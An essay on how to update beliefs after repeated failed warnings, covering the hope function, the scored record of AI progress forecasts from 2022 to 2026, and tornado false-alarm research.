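Laplace's rule assumes an unlimited supply of trials, but in many searches each failure leaves fewer places to look. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, all equally likely, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else.

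Suppose a letter is certain to be in one of ten drawers, two of which are locked. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six are left, four of them unlocked. The chance that the letter is in an unlocked drawer is then 4/6, and the chance that it is in the next drawer opened is 1/6.

| Drawers found empty | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
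| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Suppose the chance that the letter is in a desk of n drawers starts at L. After i empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk is L(n − i)/(n − iL), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is L/(n − iL). Each empty drawer lowers the chance for the desk and raises the chance for the next drawer. An enthusiast and a sceptic can therefore both be right when the enthusiast says that the next attempt has a better chance than the last one and the sceptic says that the whole project looks worse than it did.

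Falk and colleagues gave 61 students this problem and a similar one about a late-night bus, and nobody got the numbers right. Only 12 saw that one chance falls while the other rises. Some kept the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty, while others took off ten percentage points for each empty drawer. In a new group, a third solved the version with locked drawers, but none of them then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure.

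Suppose somebody gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years, spread evenly, which is roughly Hubinger's figure. If five years pass safely, they should put the chance for the remaining five at about 5%, mainly because half the time has gone. Their estimate for the next year alone would rise slightly, from 1% to 1.05%.

Someone who starts out certain will stay certain however many empty drawers they find. Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so he is still sure after smashing five of them. People can also learn little from a search because they keep looking in the same places. Falk and colleagues imagine an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened. After seven random looks, the chance that the letter is in her desk is still 61%, but the chance that she will find it on her next look is only 8%. Researchers who keep returning to the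 same failed idea are in much the same position.

### A danger that grows

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander describes a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient takes both without harm. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

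If the doctor had thought that the lethal dose was equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg, he would have put the risk of the 100 mg dose at 5%. After ruling out the amounts already shown to be safe, he would have put the risk at 8% for 250 mg, 14% for 500 mg and 33% for 1,000 mg. He would have expected the patient to survive each of the first three doses, with a 75% chance of surviving all three. By the fourth dose, his record would have looked terrible, even though his warning mattered most then because the risk was at its highest.

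The safe doses do provide some information. A patient who has taken 500 mg safely is unlikely to be harmed by 510 mg. But this doesn't show that 1,000 mg is safe, so it matters how much each dose exceeds the last.

Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake about AI. When California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of very large AI models, some critics said safety advocates had already worried about models a hundred times smaller and then ten times smaller, and that both had turned out to be harmless. Alexander replies that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems in the year 2500. If AI will become dangerous at some size and nobody knows which, checking each new size is reasonable, even though the first few checks will probably find nothing.

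Alexander admits making this mistake himself about Joe Biden's age. Opponents questioned Biden's mental sharpness in 2020 and 2022, and both times he then performed well in public. When they raised the question again in 2024, Alexander assumed they had discredited themselves. But he puts the chance of an old man developing dementia at about 4% a year, so after two years without checking, he should have allowed for a risk of about 8%, whatever he thought of the people raising it.

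### How much trust a failure should cost

The doctor would deserve less sympathy if he had said each time that the next dose would almost certainly be fatal, because a failed warning should reduce trust in a confident forecaster far more than in a cautious one.

Alexander illustrates this with the fear that sending a new kind of weapon to Ukraine might provoke Vladimir Putin into using a tactical nuclear weapon. Under one theory, each new weapon has a 2% chance of doing so, and under the other it has none. If someone starts out thinking the theories equally likely, and three new weapons arrive without a nuclear attack, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. This is because that outcome had a 94% chance under the first theory (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98) and was certain under the second.

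The same calculation works for other claims. In each row of this table, the listener starts by considering it equally likely that the stated chance is correct and that the chance is zero.

| Chance claimed for each trial | Probability that the claim is right after 3 uneventful trials | After 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

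Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author applied this to AI in a 2012 paper, quoted in an editor's note to Falk and colleagues. If the chance of building AGI had been 10% every year, the probability of going 56 years without it would have been only 0.3%. At 1% a year, 56 years without AGI would have been unremarkable. The long wait is therefore strong evidence against the view that AGI was always just around the corner, but it barely counts against forecasts of a longer wait.

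Failed predictions help in judging a forecaster's next one only if the listener scores what she originally said. A forecaster who gets attention by announcing that a catastrophe is coming may find it convenient to explain afterwards that she meant a one in ten chance, but she should still be judged on the certainty she first expressed. If she did say one in ten at the time and the newspapers left it out, it is unfair to blame her for the confident forecast they printed.

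### Why a good warner is usually wrong

A hypothetical skilled forecaster watches for a rare danger that strikes on 5% of occasions. She warns of it on 90% of the occasions when it strikes and raises a false alarm on 15% of the occasions when it doesn't.

Over 1,000 occasions, she will warn of 45 of the 50 real events and raise about 142 false alarms on the 950 occasions with no event. Of her roughly 187 warnings, 45 come true, or 24%. Her false alarm ratio, the share of her warnings that no event follows, is 76%.

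Three out of four of her warnings are wrong because safe occasions are so common that even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. For half her warnings to come true, she would have to cut that error rate from 15% to under 5%. If the danger struck on only 1% of occasions and her skill stayed the same, about 6% of her warnings would come true.

Her warnings are still very informative. Before she speaks, the chance of the event is 5%. If she warns, it rises to 24%, and if she stays silent, it falls to 0.6%. Someone who never warned of anything would be right on 95% of occasions, compared with about 85% for her, and would be no use at all. (Whether a 24% chance is worth acting on depends on what acting costs.)

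Her record can also show whether she has this skill. Even if she is as good as she claims, three in four of her warnings will fail, so a listener can excuse many false alarms. If she warned equally often but at random, only 5% of her warnings would come true. Ten false alarms in a row would have a 60% probability if she warned at random and a 6% probability if she were as good as she claims, so such a run would favour random warning by about nine to one.

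### When "not yet" becomes an excuse

Alexander sees that someone could abuse his argument. He imagines Penny Panic, who warns before every American election that if the Republicans win, they will cancel elections and rule as dictators. They win several times and it doesn't happen. Penny can't use the doctor's defence, because the danger doesn't grow with each election the way it does with each dose.

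In Penny's case, Alexander recommends keeping the same estimate until there is new evidence. Suppose a listener thought the chance was 0.00001% per term and Penny said 90%. Trusting her as much as himself, he settled on 45%. After three uneventful terms, his estimate should have fallen to 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, he should have lost trust in her slowly.

In both cases the listener should move back towards his earlier estimate, but not past it. If a pundit wrongly says that Castro will die this year, the listener should go back to the life tables, which give the death rate at each age. The pundit's failure cancels whatever extra worry he caused. It doesn't make Castro healthier than other men of his age, so a listener who ends up less worried than he was before the false alarm has overcorrected.

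A harder objection is that anybody can claim that a danger is growing. Alexander's argument assumes that the event must happen eventually, but not by any particular date. A sceptic could agree that AI will be able to hack important systems by 2500 and still see no reason to test this year's models. The case for caution now depends on how likely AI is to reach that ability soon.

The doctor can meet this objection by stating his probabilities in advance. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that the lethal dose is below 2,000 mg, with every amount equally likely, and a 20% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose a person could swallow. After a safe 500 mg he should lower the 80% to 75%, and after a safe 1,500 mg to 50%. If the patient survives 2,000 mg, the theory is wrong, and a doctor who then says that the lethal dose must be below 4,000 mg is making excuses. A forecaster can fairly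 reply "not yet" if he said beforehand how long the wait might be and grows less confident as that time passes.

### Telling a live claim from a dead one

The most important test of a prediction is whether the forecaster can explain the mechanism behind it: how a new technology could work or, for a repeated warning, what makes the event more likely now than last time. A mechanism can quickly make a dismissed claim plausible again, as Leo Szilard's idea of a neutron chain reaction did for atomic power the day after Rutherford dismissed it.

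There should also be measurable progress towards the thing predicted. When Kahn and Wiener made their list of predictions in 1967, computing was making such progress and human hibernation wasn't. The measurement has to fit the claim, though, and better robots in the laboratory may be weak evidence about sales. If the predicted date keeps getting later and nothing measurable has improved, the listener should treat each delay as further evidence against the prediction.

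If a forecast doesn't state a probability, nobody can tell whether its failure should reduce trust in the forecaster slightly or almost completely. A forecast without a date never definitively fails, because the event could still happen later. A forecast that lacks both may still be true, but its supporters can't reasonably object if people judge it by the base rate for similar forecasts.

Hubinger's estimate has a probability and a date, and AI systems have become measurably more capable. The estimate is weakest on mechanism, which Philip Ball criticised in his complaints about Coxon's story and Hubinger's unexplained 10%. Those complaints are much better objections than pointing to Gates's promise about spam, because the better the answer to them, the higher the probability should be.

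## How predictions of AI progress have scored

Evan Hubinger's forecast doesn't fall due until 2036, but many shorter forecasts about AI already have. Since 2022, several groups have recorded what they expected AI to do within a few years and later checked the results. Most people in these surveys underestimated AI, while the best-known predictions by individuals mostly overestimated it.

### The 2022 tournament

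Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about human survival to 2100. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

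Four of these asked how well AI would do on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, or in competition. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
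|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower progress than occurred. How badly this reflects on them depends on how closely the four questions were linked. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of getting all four results, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same improvement in language models raised all four scores. If the questions were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four results would equal the lowest single probability, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters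 and 8.6% for the experts.

So the experts may just have had bad luck of a kind that happens about one time in twelve. The results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if we treat the questions as independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if we treat them as one question. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because the tests measure similar skills in the same few systems.

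The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on both questions. They expected faster progress in both climate technology and AI, so their greater accuracy on AI may be due as much to general optimism as to knowledge.

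Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median wasn't clearly better than extending the trend.

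Always predicting that nothing will change is the purest form of blanket scepticism. This rule scored well on the list as a whole but would have been badly wrong about the AI tests, which someone looking only at the total score would miss.

Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks such as extinction. The next large batch of questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

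An earlier set of forecasts had underestimated progress on two of these tests, MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the actual scores were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible.

An older Metaculus tournament had more varied questions and errors. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, and by June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. The combined forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. They were too low on benchmarks but too high on computing power and the number of research papers. Some of those questions had little to do with AI progress, though. One set was about a ranking of the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may also depend on when conferences set their deadlines.

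### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress that year, and 421 took part. Most were early in their careers and took AI very seriously. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. They therefore seemed especially likely to overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

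| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
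| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen of them had given and found two likely explanations. Some relied on a general sense that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend in scores. Others expected companies not to publish high hacking scores because doing so would invite scrutiny. The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubts that faults in the test held the scores down, because the models it ran had together solved 87% of the problems.

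The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks because its accuracy came partly from errors that offset each other. Early in the survey, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. People who answered before the announcement guessed much too low, and people who answered after it guessed slightly too high. The overall median was within a point of the right answer.

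Revenue was the biggest surprise. It grew nearly fivefold over the year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. The survey's starting figure was already out of date, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. That explains part of the error, but tripling the correct figure still gives only $19.2 billion.

About a third of respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The range contained it 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, so respondents were slightly too cautious there. The figure was 70% on Cybench and only 58% on revenue. They were least calibrated about revenue, where they had less good data to extrapolate from than for the benchmarks.

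The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, but three decisions by one company are too few to judge the forecasters.

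Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. As in the 2022 tournament, people who agreed about the next year's test scores could still disagree sharply about AI's long-term future.

### The expert panel

The largest current exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The institute regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

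In late 2025, the panel predicted how AI would score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

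A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The new model therefore added only two to what AI could already do. On a test this small, solving a few more problems can raise the score by a large percentage. Even so, the median expert had expected the best model to solve only about two of the 15 by the end of 2026.

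In April and May 2026, the panel made forecasts about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best model at the time managed tasks of an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly matched the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

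By October 2026, more of the panel's forecasts could be checked. One member, Benjamin Todd, had argued in March 2025 that AI might well reach human level by 2030, and readers had accused him of believing company hype. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that he was too cautious. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

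Todd gives two explanations for his mistakes that others could learn from. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on these tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

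Todd has an obvious interest in finding that AI beat expectations. Scoring these forecasts before their deadline also favours his conclusion, because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong early, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may yet turn out too high, as he admits. But the panel's FrontierMath forecasts have already proved far too low, and waiting until the deadline can't change that.

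The panel even underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. In a survey published in February 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat their record on the ForecastBench test by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

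AI systems have drawn with superforecasters on ForecastBench but not yet beaten them, and some superforecasters had argued that a win there wouldn't mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) lists their objections: the human record dates from 2024, many of the questions are about weather, sport and finance, where having plenty of data helps, and so many AI systems enter that one may eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the objections are reasonable. They don't apply as well to the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines answered the same questions at the same time.

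### How far out the mathematicians' machines were

Predictions about mathematics missed by the widest margin in both directions. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. The expert panel was more hopeful, but gave only a 60% chance that AI would even substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

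At the other extreme, *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Aidan McLau, who thought there was a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm it.

If the proof holds up, McLau was wrong by about nine months and the median researcher by about 28 years. McLau still loses points under the usual scoring rules, and anyone who doubted him gains them, because the question was about 2025. A near miss on a yes-or-no question with a deadline counts as a complete failure, so a sceptic can be scored correct on every such question until the year the event happens and still have badly misjudged when it would come.

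### AI 2027

The most detailed forecast that people accuse of overstatement is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, AI taking over programming and then AI research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) assessed the scenario's first year by measuring how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so that 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65.

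The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, so AI had made about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted.

The overall grade depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting all 15 equally gives an average of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The project preferred to average by category, which gave it the lower mark. It was less strict with itself on the length of programming task that AI could handle. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in its forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on its published graph, which contained an error. The second number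 is fairer because it measures progress against what readers were told to expect.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. The higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that events were catching up with the scenario, because the project had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power from the calculation. The project also admitted some clear misses. AI was far less prominent in opinion polls than the scenario predicted, and the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects and given them priority for computing power.

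The most awkward result was for how much AI speeds up AI research, because the whole scenario depends on it. The newsletter Second Thoughts questioned the overall grade because progress on this measure was only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the graders replied that the number was low mostly because they had since decided that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, which made later progress look small. METR ran a trial that year in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools.

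Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. The timeline roughly matched what the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought most likely when they began writing, but Lifland's median for AI that could program better than any person was 2030. Critics who treat 2027 as the whole team's prediction are therefore scoring a claim the team didn't quite make, although the team did choose the title *AI 2027*.

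### Famous predictions that AI would do more

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true. This one-in-five success rate shouldn't be used as a base rate for AI forecasts, because the loudest predictions are mostly extreme ones. But prominent people made the four that failed, so it is worth checking what they said.

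In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. This was a forecast about capability, followed by career advice based on it, but lists of failed predictions tend to shorten it to a claim that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Programs can now match radiologists on some narrow tasks. But reading images is only part of the job, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists, so the advice was bad even on a generous reading of the forecast.

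Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, but he didn't say whose code. If he meant all programmers, he was clearly wrong by September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed. He later claimed that it had come true for many teams at Anthropic, a much smaller claim about the people most likely to use the company's product.

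Todd thinks that company leaders have been only a little too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. The rule works better for what models can do than for promises about the wider world. AI Forecast Ledger counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a failure. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* calls this "mostly false", since AI was already better than people at some things and much worse at others.

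Musk also promised in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars of all makes made only 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. He would still have missed his deadline if he had allowed three times as long. A robotaxi company needs vehicles, permits and a very low accident rate, and progress on a benchmark provides none of these.

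A bigger test will be Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's vague wording as a claim that could turn out false, then estimates about a 6% chance that it comes true. It also gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

### The sceptics' own records

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every New Year since. Few forecasters, sceptical or optimistic, have checked their own work so regularly. He correctly predicted that driverless cars would take much longer than their makers promised.

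Many of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. For example, he thinks nobody will build a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He will be wrong only if such a robot arrives before then, and right if it arrives in 2049 or never. Scoring these predictions can therefore show that he was too sceptical, but not that he was too optimistic. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he later counted large language models as fulfilling this prediction. A stricter scorer might have disagreed, because large language models are a form of deep learning.

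Gary Marcus is harder to score because his claims vary so much in precision. For 2025, he predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. That prediction has a number and a deadline, and a panel of judges could settle it. But when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that there would be rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd considers Schmidt one of the few people who got this right. If "pure fantasy" means a chance of 5% or less, Marcus's comment scores almost as badly as a single forecast can.

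Marcus tends to do well when he predicts that something won't happen within a year, but so would someone who made that prediction every time.

In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his university exams, and it got a D. He then bet that no AI would get an A on at least five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the first one that March, about two months after ChatGPT's D. Caplan had looked carefully at what the system could do, as people usually ask sceptics to do, but he judged it by its current mark rather than by how fast the marks were rising.

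Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true at the time but no longer is. He has since worked with an AI forecasting company. His original claim was about the present, and readers who took it as a claim about the next few years would have been badly wrong.

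### Is capability underrated and adoption overrated?

Epoch AI thinks its survey mostly supports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that AI models become more impressive as fast as enthusiasts predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The results are still too mixed to justify raising every forecast of what AI can do and lowering every forecast of how much people will use it.

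| | Forecasters expected too little | Forecasters expected too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Scores on MATH, MMLU, Cybench and FrontierMath; olympiad gold | SWE-bench Verified; AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 |
| **Price** | The fall in the cost of solar power | The fall in the cost of green hydrogen |
| **Adoption** | AI companies' revenue; the share of work done with AI | Robotaxis; carbon capture; AI agents at work in 2025 |
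| **Social effect** | | Public concern about AI |

The rule does worst on adoption. Both the 2025 survey and the panel's superforecasters underestimated revenue, which comes from people paying to use AI. Todd reports that most of the panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the real figure was 5.7%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that close to 53% of the population used generative AI within three years of its mass launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet.

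The adoption forecasts that failed were mostly for technologies that need new equipment or that replace a worker outright. An office worker can try a chatbot in a minute and keep her job. Before a robotaxi can carry one passenger, someone has to build the car, insure it and get permission to run it, and the passenger has to trust it. How hard a technology is to start using seems to explain more of the misses than whether the forecast was about capability or adoption.

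Todd and most of the other forecasters were cautious about AI's wider economic effects. They expected no large change in output or employment by now, and there has not been one.

Whether forecasts were too low or too high also varied with who made them. Those that were too low came mainly from surveys of hundreds of people, and the median of a large group rarely predicts anything dramatic. Those that were too high came mainly from individuals whose predictions became famous, several of whom sell AI. There are therefore plenty of true examples to convince people who follow the news that AI forecasts are hype, and people who read survey results that experts are too timid.

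A sensible forecast for a steadily rising benchmark starts by extending the recent trend. When a company leader gives a date for a new capability, it is reasonable to expect the capability somewhat later without dismissing the prediction. A promise that AI will soon replace a whole occupation, or put a million machines on the road, deserves much more doubt.

However, nearly all of the forecasts that were too low fell due between 2022 and 2026, when language models improved unusually fast, and that improvement explains most of the misses. If progress slows, many forecasts that now seem too low will look right, and people who have learned to add a bit to every estimate will overestimate all of them at once.

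## Whether false alarms make people stop responding

The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people less likely to respond to a new warning. Katja Grace and Ioan Marc Jones disagree about it. Grace would accept ninety-nine false alarms to stop one wolf attack, but Jones thinks the public has heard so many alarms about technology that it no longer knows what to believe. Most research on the effect concerns the weather, because weather services issue many warnings and record how they turn out.

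### What a false alarm can damage

In the experiments behind *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with a painful shock and then cancelled it. He found that each false alarm made them trust the warning system less, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. People who stop believing warnings become complacent and don't take shelter.

After a false alarm, people may stop responding because they trust the source less, think the event less likely, or are less willing to take the trouble to respond. Any of these can happen without the others. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites evidence that people think an uncertain event less likely when they learn its chances from experience than when they read them as a number. He also points out that evacuating is a certain loss while staying put is a gamble, and that people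 who face only losses often prefer to gamble. Responding may seem even more burdensome after a false alarm. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, observes that people can feel foolish for having believed the warning and assume that they prepared for nothing.

In July 2020, workers accidentally set off the siren that warns the small town of Carnation, in Washington State, that the dam above it has failed. A recorded message told everyone to evacuate, and the roads jammed. It was the first of eight false alarms in four years. Collienne Becker, who had stood in her driveway expecting to drown, told Nautilus that she would still panic if the siren sounded again, but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, but nobody joined him.

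People are sometimes right to respond less after false alarms. If warnings come true less often than someone thought, she should believe the next one less. The cry-wolf effect does harm when people ignore warnings that are still worth heeding.

### What people do when three-quarters of warnings are false

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, even if one touches down just outside it.

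Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), a tornado's expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and its expected injuries 14 to 32% higher, other things being equal, depending on how they defined the area and the period. They also found that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of notice did. The Weather Service therefore probably couldn't save lives just by warning more readily, because the extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit of catching more tornadoes.

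That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter had no record of what the victims did when they heard the warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households in 17 places between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning there. They asked what each household had done and how common false alarms were in the area, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. Almost 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. The Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning turns out to be false, so people must judge for themselves.

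The actual false alarm ratio predicted whether people protected themselves, but their beliefs about how common false alarms were did not. The estimates imply that where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, households had about 18% lower odds of doing anything to protect themselves and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

Trainor and colleagues rightly urge caution about this result. Their response rate was only 11%, and 31% of the people they reached were over 65, compared with 13% of local residents. Households in the same county also share the same ratio, so the study compared 17 ratios rather than 804. The places differed in many other ways, including the weather, since some had a false alarm and others had a violent tornado.

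*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reported a different result from four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. As in the earlier study, people thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Oddly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously.

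### Why the tornado studies disagree

These studies measured different things. Casualties depend on what a fairly small number of people do when a tornado reaches them. If false alarms discourage only some of the people in the most danger from responding, deaths could rise noticeably while a survey of a whole region shows no effect. Surveys can also be inaccurate because people who have just been through a storm may remember the real danger and forget the false alarms before it.

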